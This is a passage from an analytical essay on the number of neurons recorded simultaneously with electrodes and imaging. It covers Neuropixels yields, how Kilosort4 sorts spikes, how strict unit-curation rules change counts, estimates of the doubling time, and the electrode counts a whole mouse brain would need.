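Seven probes recorded fewer neurons than six, and only slightly more than two probes had recorded in a mouse. Trautmann and colleagues attribute the low yields in the two largest set-ups to imperfect recording conditions unrelated to the insertion hardware. They may well be right, and two sessions are too few to establish a trend. Still, each additional probe is another thing that can go wrong during an experiment, so an experimenter can't estimate the yield of seven probes by multiplying the yield of one good probe by seven.

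The recording from the face areas yielded 505 multi-units in addition to the 622 single units. Trautmann and colleagues report the total as 1,127 units, the largest number recorded simultaneously in their paper. The six-probe session recorded more single units if its 1,012 neurons were all well isolated. The 622 single units from the face areas are also fewer than the 741 neurons that Jun and colleagues recorded with two probes eight years earlier.

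Neither figure is the upper limit for electrical recording. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that simultaneous electrical recordings have grown from a few hundred neurons in 2008 to several thousand with high-density probes. The mouse with two probes yielded 370 neurons per probe, and at that rate 3,000 neurons would take about eight probes. The equipment can support that many, though the calculation assumes that every probe does as well as those two did. "Several thousand" is also much less precise than a count from a named experiment, and such a total depends heavily on whether it includes multi-units. On the evidence here, a little over 1,000 simultaneous units is well documented, and a record of several thousand is plausible.

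Putting more channels on each probe would also increase the count. In 2021 Harris told the Simons Foundation about plans for a version called NXT, funded by a $13.5 million grant from the BRAIN Initiative, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health. It would be about the size of the 2.0 probe but read roughly 2,000 sites at once, and he expected prototypes in 2024. At the yields Jun and colleagues reported, 0.54 to 0.96 neurons per channel, one such probe would record about 1,100 to 1,900 neurons.

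### Brain-computer interfaces

Companies and hospitals also implant electrodes in people to let them control a computer or robotic arm with brain activity alone. Some of these brain-computer interfaces have more channels than a Neuropixels probe. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on thin, flexible threads, while Trautmann and colleagues put the limit for Utah arrays and similar surface arrays at 256 channels.

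Recording as many neurons as possible isn't the main goal for most of these devices. A person who uses one to move a cursor needs signals that last for years. Software can often work out the intended movement from the rate of spikes on each electrode, even if several neurons produced them, so engineers have less reason to sort the spikes into single units.

Older implants give a rough idea of how many neurons 1,024 electrodes might record. That many electrodes would yield 1,280 units at the rate of the small Utah array that Rousche and colleagues used as an example, and about 360 at the rate of Nicolelis and colleagues' best macaque recording, if that recording came from the animal with 704 wires. The range is wide because yield depends on the tissue, the age of the implant and how strictly the researchers sort spikes. Electrodes on separate threads are also often too far apart to pick up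 the same neuron, which makes sorting harder than along a Neuropixels shank.

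## Spike sorting and the number of neurons a probe really yields

Trautmann and colleagues used probes that each read 384 channels. They isolated 446 neurons with one probe, but averaged about 110 per probe in a session with seven. Some of this variation comes from the tissue and the condition of the probes. Neuron counts also depend on the spike-sorting software and on researchers' criteria for accepting a unit as a neuron.

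The number of channels on a probe doesn't directly give the number of neurons it records, because each site picks up several neurons and each neuron appears on several sites. Spikes also overlap. In *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues write that a spike spans about 50 micrometres of the probe and lasts about 2 milliseconds. If a neuron has six neighbours within that range, each firing randomly 5 times a second, the chance that one of its spikes overlaps a neighbour's is 1 − e^(−30 × 0.004), or about 11%. The combined waveform may not resemble either spike.

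### Why people stopped sorting by hand

Drawing cluster boundaries by hand was already slow with a tetrode, whose four channels give six plots when plotted in pairs. Plotting 384 channels in pairs would give 73,536. Nearly all of these would be useless because few neurons' spikes appear on both channels, but even the ten channels around one neuron give 45 plots. The clusters also move when the brain shifts, so the person sorting them would have to redraw the boundaries for later parts of the recording.

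The results of hand sorting also depend on who does it. Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting*, report that many laboratories still sorted entirely by hand, and call such methods nearly impossible to standardise. Software took over the clustering first, leaving people to check its output. In one two-hour session at the Allen Institute, six Neuropixels probes produced 4,563 units, which would take one person 76 hours to check at a minute each.

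### How Kilosort4 sorts a recording

Kilosort, which dates from 2016, is the most widely used sorter for Neuropixels data. *Spike sorting with Kilosort4* (Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024) describes its fourth version.

The software first cleans the signals. It subtracts the median of all channels from each channel at every instant to remove interference that affects the whole probe, such as electrical noise in the room. It then filters out frequencies below 300 cycles a second. Spikes from neurons 100 to 1,000 micrometres away can still appear faintly on many neighbouring channels, so the software compares each channel with the 32 nearest and removes what they share.

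Next, Kilosort4 corrects for drift, the movement of the brain along the shank. The rows of sites on the first Neuropixels probe are 20 micrometres apart, so if the tissue slides by 40 micrometres, a neuron's spikes appear two rows away. Without correction, one neuron can seem to fall silent while a new one starts firing beside it. Kilosort4 uses the spikes to estimate how far the tissue has moved in each two-second stretch, then interpolates between channels to approximate what the probe would have recorded without the movement. The correction doesn't work well when sites are more than 40 micrometres apart vertically, or for tetrodes, whose wires have no well-defined arrangement.

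To find spikes, Kilosort4 compares the voltages with 46,080 simple templates, which are all the combinations of 1,536 positions on the probe, six spike shapes and five sizes. It accepts only the best match in each neighbourhood to avoid counting one spike twice, so it typically misses about half the spikes. The missed spikes do little harm at this stage, because the software only needs enough spikes from each neuron to estimate their shape. It groups similar spikes and averages each group into a new, more accurate template.

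The software then searches the recording again with these learned templates, this time separating spikes that overlap. If D is the recorded voltages, W is a template scaled to length 1, and x is the usual size of its spikes, subtracting one such spike reduces the squared voltage by

V = 2x(W·D) − x²

where W·D measures how closely the voltages follow the template. Kilosort4 picks the template and moment with the largest V, subtracts that spike, and searches what is left. Suppose spikes of 100 and 60 microvolts from two neurons coincide on a channel. A detector that only looks for large voltages would register one spike of 160 microvolts. Once Kilosort4 has subtracted the 100-microvolt template, the 60-microvolt spike remains for a later round to find. It repeats this for 50 rounds, and can subtract many spikes per round as long as they are far enough apart.

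The software then discards the templates and sorts the spikes afresh. It removes the contribution of any overlapping spikes from each spike, describes the spike by a set of numbers, and links it to the most similar spikes. Starting from 200 rough clusters, it repeatedly moves each spike to the cluster that contains most of its neighbours, with a penalty that stops large clusters from absorbing everything. This usually produces too many clusters. Pachitariu and colleagues prefer this error because it is much easier to recognise that two clusters belong to one neuron than to correctly split a cluster that mixes two neurons.

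Kilosort4 uses two tests, which human curators also rely on, to determine which clusters to merge. It first places the spikes of both clusters along the line on which the clusters are best separated. A histogram with two humps and a clear dip between them suggests two neurons. But drift or a change in spike shape can also give one neuron two humps, so Kilosort4 then checks spike timing. After a spike, a neuron can't fire again for roughly 1 to 5 milliseconds, its refractory period. If two clusters come from one neuron, a spike in one should almost never occur within that time of a spike in the other.

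For example, two clusters might each contain 10 spikes a second over 1,000 seconds. If they came from independent neurons, the cross-correlogram would hold about 100 counts in each 1-millisecond bar, or 500 in the five bars around zero. Kilosort4 treats the clusters as one neuron if those five bars hold fewer than 125 counts, a quarter of the expected number, and if so low a count would be unlikely by chance. It applies a stricter version of this test to each finished unit, and labels the unit well isolated only if its own spikes come too close together less than a tenth as often as chance would predict.

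Pachitariu and colleagues tested the software by switching off one part at a time. Removing drift correction, the separation of overlapping spikes or the timing test worsened the results most. Correcting drift separately at different depths made surprisingly little difference, perhaps because the later clustering fixed many of the errors.

### Tests with known answers

The most direct way to check a sorter is to record one neuron simultaneously with the probe and a second electrode inside or against the cell, then see whether the sorter recovers the same spikes from the probe. According to the Allen Institute's Buccino and colleagues, these experiments are so difficult that all of them together cover no more than a few dozen neurons. They also can't show how many neurons a sorter missed in total, because the experimenter knows the true spikes of only one cell in each recording. *SpikeForest,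 reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* provides standard tests of ten sorters on recordings with known spikes, but the project's maintainers haven't added more recent software.

Most tests therefore use simulated spikes. Pachitariu and colleagues built artificial recordings with 600 neurons, using spike shapes from real experiments and several patterns of drift. They scored each neuron as 1 minus the rate of missed spikes minus the rate of false ones. For example, a neuron that fires 1,000 times scores 0.8 if the sorter's unit contains 900 of those spikes plus 100 from elsewhere. They counted a neuron as found if it scored above 0.8.

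Kilosort4 found 80 to 90% of the neurons. IronClust, the closest competitor from outside the Kilosort family, found about 50%. Kilosort4 and the other sorters also typically produced 50 to 100 units that looked well isolated but didn't resemble any neuron closely enough to count as a match. Pachitariu and colleagues think these units were probably fragments of real neurons, but counting them would still add roughly 8 to 17% to a total of 600.

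The Allen Institute group compared Kilosort4 with the older Kilosort2.5 by adding artificial spikes to real recordings, which preserves the recordings' noise and drift. They added only ten artificial neurons at a time to avoid changing the recording much, and tested 4,800 in total. Kilosort4 recovered 3,652 of them (76%) and Kilosort2.5 recovered 3,046 (63%). These figures include very poor matches, with an accuracy as low as 0.2. Accuracy here is the number of correctly matched spikes divided by the number of spikes in the neuron, the unit or both.

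Both studies favour Kilosort4, but I give more weight to the Allen Institute's because Kilosort4's developers designed the other test. *KIASORT*'s developers report that their newer sorter beats Kilosort4 when neighbouring neurons drift by different amounts, but they also relied on their own simulations. The artificial neurons in the Allen Institute's test fired 15 times a second on average and had spikes of 50 to 200 microvolts, so sorters may do considerably worse on neurons that fire rarely or have weak spikes.

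### Six sorters on the same recording

In a 2020 comparison, Buccino and colleagues ran six spike sorters on 15 minutes of mouse data from a Neuropixels probe with 246 active channels. They also ran the sorters on a simulated recording of 250 neurons.

| Sorter | Units in the mouse | Units in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tridesclous | 187 | 189 |
| HerdingSpikes2 | 210 | 233 |
| IronClust | 233 | 283 |
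| HDSort | 317 | 458 |
| Kilosort2 | 446 | 415 |
| SpyKING Circus | 628 | 343 |

In the mouse recording, the highest unit count among the six sorters was more than three times the lowest. All six agreed on only 33 units, even though Buccino and colleagues required just half of the spikes to match. They compare this with a total of 2,031 units, which exaggerates the disagreement because it adds the six lists together and so counts a neuron found by every sorter six times. The shortest list has 187 units, so that is the most all six could have agreed on. They agreed on about 18% of that number, which is still very low.

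The simulation shows that much of the disagreement came from false units. Kilosort2 found 245 of the 250 neurons accurately, far more than most of its rivals, but it also produced 147 false units and 21 duplicates. Counting all 415 of its units as neurons would overestimate the true number by two-thirds. Pachitariu and colleagues object that this kind of simulation produces unrealistic spike shapes, which they say explains the false units.

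They may be partly right, but human curators also rejected many of Kilosort2's units in the real recording. Two experts each checked its output and discarded the same 174 units, 39% of the original 446. Of the 351 units that at least one of them kept, both kept only 226.

Running several sorters can help. In the simulation, nearly every false unit appeared in only one sorter's output, so keeping only units that at least two sorters found would remove most of them. In the mouse recording, this rule left 263 units. However, it also discards real neurons that only the best sorter found, especially when a researcher compares just two or three sorters. A 2025 review, *Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays*, reports that researchers still don't agree on the best sorter.

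### Automating the checks

Several groups have also tried to automate the checking. One tool, UnitRefine, was trained on 11 mouse recordings that two experts had labelled by hand. *Power Pixels*, which describes a software pipeline that includes UnitRefine, explains that the tool uses a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on whether a unit is a single neuron. Its developers claim that it performs as well as a human. However, the training recordings came from only three parts of the mouse brain, the tool also learns the experts' mistakes, and users can't adjust how strict it is.

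*SpikeCleaner* (Zutshi, Berezhnoi and colleagues, 2026) labels Kilosort's units as noise, multi-unit or good according to standard criteria for firing rate, spike timing and spike shape. *AECuration* (2025) classifies individual events instead of whole units. In tests of the tool, a unit counted as neural if at least 95% of its events were spikes, and as a hybrid if between 50% and 95% were. These tools make the checks faster and more consistent, but someone still has to choose the cut-offs or supply the labels.

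Some researchers still check spike-sorting output by hand. For the 2026 study *Low-dimensional population dynamics in the brainstem gate REM sleep*, the team ran Kilosort2 or Kilosort4, then merged some units and rejected others by hand.

### 621,733 units or 75,708 neurons

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, has published both a loose and a strict count for one large dataset. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) combined recordings from 12 laboratories, in which 139 mice performed the same decision-making task, and sorted the data with a modified version of Kilosort2.5.

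| | All sorted units | Well-isolated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Total, 699 probe insertions | 621,733 | 75,708 |
| Average per probe | 889 | 108 |
| Average per channel | 2.3 | 0.28 |
| Average per session, 459 sessions | 1,355 | 165 |

The paper's abstract gives the figure as "621,733 neurons", but according to the main text, this includes units that mix several neurons. Both totals are sums over many sessions, most of them with two probes, so the last row is closest to the number of neurons recorded at the same time.

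In *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice*, Banga, Benson and colleagues (2025) counted a unit as well isolated only if it passed three tests. Its median spike size had to exceed 50 microvolts. The distribution of its spike sizes could not be cut off at the low end, which would suggest that the software had missed smaller spikes. The timing of its spikes had to give at least 90% confidence that fewer than 10% of them came from other neurons.

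Only 12% of units passed all three. The loose count is 8.2 times the strict one, a difference of about three doublings, or about 22 years of growth at Stevenson and Kording's rate of one doubling every 7.4 years.

The true number of neurons the probes detected is probably in between. Many of the 546,025 rejected units contain real spikes, either from several neurons together or from one neuron whose spikes the software only partly captured. The strict count is safer for studying what individual neurons do, but it doesn't include every neuron near the probe.

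Less demanding rules give a higher yield. By August 2025, the Allen Institute's software had processed data from 3,126 probes, and more than 700,000 units had passed its default tests, an average of at least 224 per probe. That is about twice the brain-wide map's average. The two groups recorded from different places and did not always use the same version of Kilosort, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

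To compare yields more fairly, Banga and colleagues re-sorted data from two other groups with their own software and applied the same tests to all three datasets. Yield did not differ significantly between the datasets, but it varied strongly between brain regions. It varied even among their own insertions, which all aimed at the same spot in the brain and yielded 105 neurons on average, with a standard deviation of 53.

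The same caution applies to the Allen Institute session with 4,563 units from six probes, which seems to show that researchers can record several thousand neurons at once. If only 12% of those units passed the brain-wide map's tests, the strict count would be about 560.

### Which neurons the rules leave out

Strict rules also change what kinds of neurons remain. If spikes must exceed 50 microvolts, the formula for how a spike fades with distance, with an r₀ of 28 micrometres, implies that a strong neuron whose spike starts at 1 millivolt can be detected out to 84 micrometres, and a weak one that starts at 0.1 millivolts only out to 19. The volume of tissue sampled around a long shank grows with the square of this distance, so if both kinds were equally common, the probe would record about 19 strong neurons for every weak one.

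Quiet neurons are at a disadvantage because the timing test needs many spikes. Suppose that 10% of a unit's spikes really come from another cell. If the unit fires R times a second for T seconds, the expected number of spikes that fall within a refractory period τ of a spike from the other cell is roughly

E = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × R² × T × τ

If the experimenter sees no such spikes, her confidence that the unit is cleaner than this is 1 − e^(−E), so 90% confidence requires E to be at least 2.3. With an hour of data and a refractory period of 10 milliseconds, the longest that Banga and colleagues test, R has to be at least 0.6 spikes per second. A neuron that fires once every two seconds would fail even if the software had sorted every spike correctly.

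Other common rules have a similar effect. The Allen Institute's default tests reject units that are absent for more than 20% of a recording, which can exclude a neuron that fires only during one part of an experiment. *Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode* excluded units from its rodent recordings if they fired less than once in ten seconds, along with most units whose spikes were below about 30 microvolts. It kept such units in its human recordings because there were few good ones, and excluding the rest would have left too few neurons to analyse.

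A modern probe stays in place, so it may well record the quiet cells that experimenters with a single movable electrode moved past, but those cells often fire too few spikes to pass the tests. Longer recordings help, but because E depends on the square of the firing rate, accepting neurons that fire half as often requires recording for four times as long.

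## Later estimates of the doubling time, and why growth looked smooth

Stevenson and Kording fitted their doubling time of 7.4 years to recordings from before Neuropixels. Researchers have since repeated the fit with newer recordings, and each time the doubling time came out shorter. The refits use published neuron counts, so differences in what laboratories accept as a neuron affect the estimates.

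### The refits

By 2021 Stevenson had lowered his estimate to 6 years. Carandini then asked why growth should follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart, since some technologies improve faster and faster. Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist who writes the blog xcorr, examined this using the electrode recordings that Urai and colleagues had collected. He first fitted a constant doubling time, which came to 4.5 years, but this curve fitted the early decades poorly. A curve with a shrinking doubling time fitted much better and gave a doubling time of 3.6 years in 2021. Stevenson reran the analysis with slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years.

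*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a later survey of how neuroscience might help make AI safer, used only recordings from after 1990.

| Estimate | Data and model | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 56 studies since the 1950s, straight line through the logarithms | 7.4 ± 0.4 |
| Stevenson, by 2021 | Updated survey | 6 |
| xcorr, 2021 | Urai's electrode data, Poisson model with a constant rate | 4.5 |
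| xcorr, 2021 | Same data, Poisson model with an accelerating rate | 3.6 in 2021 (3.5 to 3.7) |
| Stevenson's reply, 2021 | Slightly different models | 4.5 to 5.6 |
| Mineault and colleagues, 2024 | Electrode recordings after 1990, straight line through the logarithms | 5.2 ± 0.2 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how heavily each model weights the largest recordings. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms gives every study the same weight, so a 20% error matters as much for a count of 10 neurons as for a count of 1,000. In a Poisson model, a count with an expected value of μ has a standard deviation of √μ, which is about 32% of an expected count of 10 but only about 3% of an expected count of 1,000. The fitted curve therefore stays much closer to the large counts. A study with 1,000 neurons has as much influence on the fit as a hundred studies with 10 neurons each.

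Suppose the highest number of neurons recorded at once doubles every 8 years for 32 years, then every 4 years for 16 years. Counts taken every 8 years would be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 256. A straight line through their logarithms gives a doubling time of 6.2 years, while a Poisson fit to the same counts gives 4.6. A straight line through the logarithms of only the last four gives 4.7. The published estimates differ in much the same way. They are longest when the early decades get full weight, and shorter when the model or the choice of data favours recent recordings.

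The Poisson assumption suits random, independent events, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter. Neuron yields vary far more than a Poisson model predicts. Jun and colleagues isolated 206 neurons with one Neuropixels probe and an average of 370 per probe with two. If the expected number were 290, the typical deviation under a Poisson model would be 17, but both results are almost five times that far from 290. Mineault found that imaging data varied too much for the Poisson model and switched to one that allows more scatter. He kept the Poisson model for electrodes, so his range of 3.5 to 3.7 years is probably much too narrow.

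His accelerating curve is a double exponential, which one can write as

log₂ N(t) = a + b × e^(ct)

The doubling time is 1/(b × c × e^(ct)), which shrinks by the same percentage every year. If the curve continues, it reaches a million neurons by 2045. Getting there from 1,000 neurons in 2021 would take ten doublings in 24 years, or one every 2.4 years on average, so the projection depends on the doubling time continuing to fall well below 3.6 years. xcorr notes that the projection does not account for possible ceilings or entirely new methods.

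One very successful probe could also have made growth speed up temporarily. Mineault and colleagues found that nine of the ten largest electrode recordings used multi-shank Neuropixels set-ups. As laboratories adopted these probes, counts would have risen quickly for a few years, and a model that gives most weight to large counts would mainly reflect that rise. Such a jump is hard to distinguish from steady acceleration using data that end in 2021, but the two lead to very different forecasts.

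### The forecast for 2026

Stevenson and Kording's forecast of about 1,000 neurons recorded at once by 2026 was about right for electrodes. Trautmann and colleagues recorded 1,012 neurons with six probes in 2025. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025), a review of electrode designs, lists two flexible-electrode systems that recorded more. One recorded 1,355 single units from 1,024 sites, and the other an average of 1,401 from 3,072 sites.

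The forecast may have come true much earlier. Steinmetz and colleagues wrote in 2018 that experimenters could insert eight Neuropixels probes into one mouse and record from more than 3,000 sites at once, about ten times as many as with any previous technology. That many sites would give roughly 1,700 to 3,000 neurons, based on the number of neurons per site that Jun and colleagues reported.

Stevenson and Kording had also named calcium imaging as a way to reach 1,000 neurons, and physiologists using it did so almost immediately. Marblestone and colleagues reported in 2013 that microscopes could already record about 100,000 neurons in larval zebrafish, which are transparent.

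Musacchio describes recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons as routine. That is generous for electrodes if only well-isolated neurons are counted, since the International Brain Laboratory's sessions, most of which used two probes, averaged 165. But the forecast was about what physiologists would be able to record, and it was right about that.

The original forecast's success doesn't help much in choosing between the doubling times, because fifteen years is a short period for growth this slow. The table projects growth at each doubling time from the 250 neurons that the forecast implied for 2011. It also shows how long electrodes would take to get from 5,000 neurons to the roughly 75 million in a mouse's brain.

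| Doubling time | Neurons in 2026, from 250 in 2011 | Years from 5,000 neurons to a mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | 1,020 | 103 |
| 6 years | 1,410 | 83 |
| 5.2 years | 1,850 | 72 |
| 4.5 years | 2,520 | 62 |
| 3.6 years | 4,490 | 50 |

The well-documented counts of 1,000 to 1,400 neurons fit a doubling time of 6 to 7.4 years. The "several thousand" that Zanichelli and colleagues report would fit a doubling time closer to 4 years. Estimates of how fast recording has grown therefore depend partly on which units are counted as neurons.

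Over the longer period, the choice of doubling time changes the estimate by half a century. A starting count of 5,000 is also optimistic, and starting from 1,000 adds 17 years at the slowest rate and 8 at the fastest. Urai and colleagues estimate that recording every neuron in a mouse's brain could take from two decades to a century, but the short end of that range makes sense only for imaging.

### Calcium imaging

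Imaging counts have grown much faster than electrode counts. Mineault and colleagues put the doubling time at 1.6 ± 0.2 years, and an earlier estimate from xcorr was a little under 2 years. Zanichelli and colleagues report growth from a few thousand neurons in 2008 to about a million in the mouse cortex by 2025. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the count doubled about every two years, as transistor counts did.

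A microscope can image many neurons through one lens, without a wire for each, so recording more of them doesn't require inserting more material into the brain. Imaging also benefits from much larger industries. According to xcorr, demand from phone makers and telecommunications companies made good light sensors very cheap.

The microscope pays for this in speed. *Multiregion neuronal activity* gives the example of light beads microscopy, which might record up to a million neurons but takes only about two images a second. A neuron that fires 10 times a second would fire five times between one image and the next. Marblestone and colleagues consider 1,000 samples a second necessary to capture the fastest trains of spikes, which electrodes manage easily. Multiplying the number of neurons by the number of samples a second gives a fairer comparison:

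| Recording | Neurons | Samples per neuron per second | Samples per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-sheet microscopy, larval zebrafish, 2013 | 100,000 | 0.8 | 80,000 |
| Light beads microscopy | 1,000,000 | 2 | 2,000,000 |
| Electrodes, timed to the millisecond | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

By this measure, imaging's thousandfold advantage shrinks to a factor of two. A faster microscope would help only up to a point, because calcium enters a firing neuron within about a millisecond but takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to clear. The best calcium-sensitive proteins in 2013 could separate successive spikes only in neurons that fired fewer than 50 to 100 times a second. Two images a second are too few to capture hippocampal replay, in which different cells fire in order within tens of milliseconds.

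Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that across all recording methods, the number of neurons multiplied by the sampling rate has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every 2.6 years. They also mention voltage imaging, which detects the electrical change directly, can show single spikes, and has advanced from hundreds of neurons to tens of thousands. No method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

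Microscopes are also limited by depth. Brain tissue scatters visible light, so a microscope that uses it can image only a few hundred micrometres down. Infrared light can extend this to more than a millimetre, while a Neuropixels probe reaches ten millimetres.

### How smooth the growth was

The number of neurons recorded at once grew unevenly. Wilson and McNaughton recorded up to 148 in 1993, and Nicolelis and colleagues reached 247 in 2003. In 2017 Jun and colleagues cited a recording of just over 300 as an example of the best results from earlier silicon probes, then reported 741 themselves. Unless someone published a larger recording in between, the record rose by about a fifth in the fourteen years after 2003 and then more than doubled in a single paper.

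A logarithmic chart makes such jumps and pauses look small. A chart running from one neuron to 10,000 covers 13.3 doublings, so if it is 13 centimetres tall, each doubling takes up about a centimetre. If progress stopped for a decade, the record would fall only about 1.3 centimetres below the fitted line. The survey's focus on large recordings smooths the chart further.

Meshulam and Bialek add that "recording from N neurons" came to mean different things as methods diversified, so a plot of the largest N over time leaves out a lot.

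None of this can create a hundredfold rise, though. Something kept raising the counts for fifty years.

### New technologies and borrowed ones

One explanation for the smooth growth is that new technologies took over as older ones levelled off. Steinmetz and colleagues describe this pattern in the number of recording sites on one shank, which grew from 1 to about 1,000. Tetrodes could record up to about 20 neurons, and silicon probes took over when bundles with more wires became too wide. Electron-beam lithography, which draws finer lines than light can, later allowed up to 200 sites on a thin shank. The connections outside the brain then limited the number of sites until engineers built circuits into the probes.

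The amount of tissue displaced per channel shows how far this went. Steinmetz and colleagues calculated it for probes inserted 1.5 millimetres into the brain:

| Device | Tissue displaced per channel, in cubic micrometres |
|---|---|
| Microwire, 50 micrometres across | 2,950,000 |
| Tetrode | 471,000 |
| Passive silicon probe with eight shanks | 44,000 |
| Neuropixels | 14,000 |

A Neuropixels channel displaces about 200 times less tissue than a microwire, but it still displaces the volume of 28 cell bodies, each 10 micrometres across.

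A series of technologies can produce exponential growth even if each one levels off. If a new technology arrives every D years and its ceiling is k times as high as the last, the long-run doubling time is

T = D × ln 2 / ln k

For example, if a new method raised the ceiling fivefold every 17 years, capacity would double every 7.3 years. But the formula assumes that new methods arrive at regular intervals and raise the ceiling by the same factor each time, and neither was true historically. Silicon probes first worked in 1970, yet microwires still held the record in 2003. This overlap between methods probably did smooth the curve, because an old method could keep improving while its successor matured. However, it explains the continued growth better than the roughly constant rate.

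The regular pace of improvement in microelectronics does not seem to explain why recording capacity grew so steadily. Probe makers borrowed lithography and later whole CMOS processes, but in large, irregular steps, such as the 23-fold reduction in feature size between the Michigan circuits of 2004 and Neuropixels. Chip-making also cannot explain the growth before silicon probes became common, because experimenters were then adding wires by hand.

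Advances in computing contributed more steadily to the growth. Steinmetz and colleagues note, for example, that newer sorting programs use inexpensive graphics processors. Experimenters needed better computers to store and sort the output of better probes, though better computers alone don't increase the number of neurons recorded.

### Several factors at once

The number of neurons in a recording is a product:

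neurons = probes × channels per probe × neurons per channel

On a logarithmic scale the factors add, so growth in one can keep the total rising when another stalls. If Nicolelis and colleagues' 247 neurons came from their monkey with 704 wires, the yield was 0.35 neurons per wire. In 2017, Jun and colleagues used only slightly more channels, 768 across two probes, but recorded 0.96 neurons per channel. In that case, nearly all of the threefold growth between these recordings came from better yield. Trautmann and colleagues then recorded 37% more neurons than Jun and colleagues by using three times as many channels, even though their yield per channel was less than half as high.

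This seems to me the best explanation of the smoothness. If five factors each improve by 2% a year, their product doubles every 7 years. If one of the five stalls for a decade, the doubling time lengthens only to 8.75 years. Real factors improve in jumps, but as long as they don't all jump or stall together, their product grows more evenly than any one of them.

Using several probes in one animal fits this pattern, because it let experimenters increase the number of neurons recorded between new probe designs. They can't keep adding probes to a mouse for long, because probes, cables and holders take up space above the skull, and each insertion can go wrong.

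Funding and coordination may have contributed to the recent acceleration. HHMI and its partners paid for a single probe that any laboratory could buy, and the BRAIN Initiative later funded a successor. According to UC San Diego's *Wired to Think*, the challenge of recording from every neuron at once partly inspired the BRAIN Initiative. But this coordinated funding came after most of the growth in the 2011 survey. The number of neurons recorded at once had already been rising when groups worked with smaller budgets and competing designs.

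### What other technologies suggest

Steady exponential improvement is common in technology. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well different formulas predicted the costs of 62 technologies. The best was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production also tends to grow exponentially. Similarly, if the number of neural recording experiments grew exponentially, practice could have driven the improvement and still produced exponential growth over time.

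Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, treated such trends as random walks with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount plus a random one. In the simplest version, where one year's random change doesn't affect the next, the typical error of a forecast is

σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of the random yearly change, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of past data. The second term is there because the forecaster also has to estimate the average rate from limited data.

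If neuron counts behaved this way with a σ of 0.2 doublings, which is an invented value, a forecast based on fifty years of data would typically be off by 0.9 doublings after 15 years. If the forecast was 1,000 neurons, the actual count could easily be 550 or 1,800. After 100 years the error would be 3.5 doublings, or a factor of 11 either way. Stevenson and Kording could therefore make a good forecast for 2026 even though no one can say when electrodes will cover a whole brain. The neuron counts also come from a selection of record-setting experiments, which are worse data than the costs of commercial products, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

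### Why neurons doubled more slowly than transistors

Transistor counts doubled about every two years. Geometry explains part of the gap. Transistors cover the area of a chip, while the wires in a shank lie side by side across its width. When transistors shrink enough to fit twice as many into an area, their width falls by a factor of √2, so only √2 times as many wires fit across the shank. Even a probe maker who kept pace with the chip industry would double the number of wires only every four years, and in practice probe makers lagged far behind the industry.

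Making electrodes smaller also doesn't change the distance between neurons, so an experimenter who wants to record many more neurons has to put electrodes in many more places. Marblestone and colleagues calculate that covering a mouse's brain would take at least 130,000 electrodes with the signal quality of 2013. Making the signal ten times cleaner would only reduce this to 38,000.

Kording wrote in 2011 that the cost of DNA sequencing had fallen even faster than the cost of computing, from billions of dollars for the first human genome to less than $2,000. A sequencing machine reads molecules from a prepared sample, so its designers, unlike the designers of neural recording devices, don't have to keep a brain alive and working around it. This was one reason he hoped to turn the recording of neural activity into a sequencing problem, by making cells write their activity into DNA.

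### How many electrodes a brain would need

The figure of 130,000 electrodes assumes perfect spike sorting, with each electrode separating all of the roughly 800 neurons within 130 micrometres. Marblestone and colleagues tested whether this is possible even in principle by treating the electrode as a communication channel. Such a channel can carry at most

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

bits a second, where B is its bandwidth and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power.

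About half of the 800 neurons are more than 100 micrometres away, so their spikes are at most 2.8 times the noise. If each of these 400 neurons fires five times a second and a spike lasts 2 milliseconds, an average of four are firing at any moment. This gives a signal-to-noise power ratio of about 16. With a bandwidth of 10,000 cycles a second, the channel can carry about 40,000 bits a second.

Reporting whether each of the 400 neurons fired in each millisecond would take 400,000 bits a second, ten times too many. Because neurons are silent most of the time, an ideal code could compress this to about 20,000 bits a second, which would just fit. But real spikes are not an ideal code, since neighbouring neurons produce similar shapes that nobody knows in advance. Marblestone and colleagues therefore took 100 neurons per electrode as a rough upper limit, and thought the sorting methods of the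 time might distinguish 10 at best.

Kaszás and colleagues find that recent studies rarely get more than three single units per electrode, and *Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode* also describes this yield as relatively low.

### Displaced tissue

Marblestone and colleagues assume that electrodes should displace no more than 1% of the brain. For N wires of radius r and average length l in a brain of volume V, this means

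π × r² × l × N < 0.01 × V

A mouse brain has a volume of about 420 cubic millimetres, and a wire would have to be about 4 millimetres long on average to reach the surface. The table also divides a heat limit of 40 milliwatts, explained below, among the electrodes.

| Neurons per electrode | Electrodes needed | Maximum wire radius | Power available per electrode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All within 130 micrometres | 130,000 | 1.6 micrometres | 310 nanowatts |
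| 100 | 750,000 | 0.67 micrometres | 53 nanowatts |
| 10 | 7,500,000 | 0.21 micrometres | 5 nanowatts |

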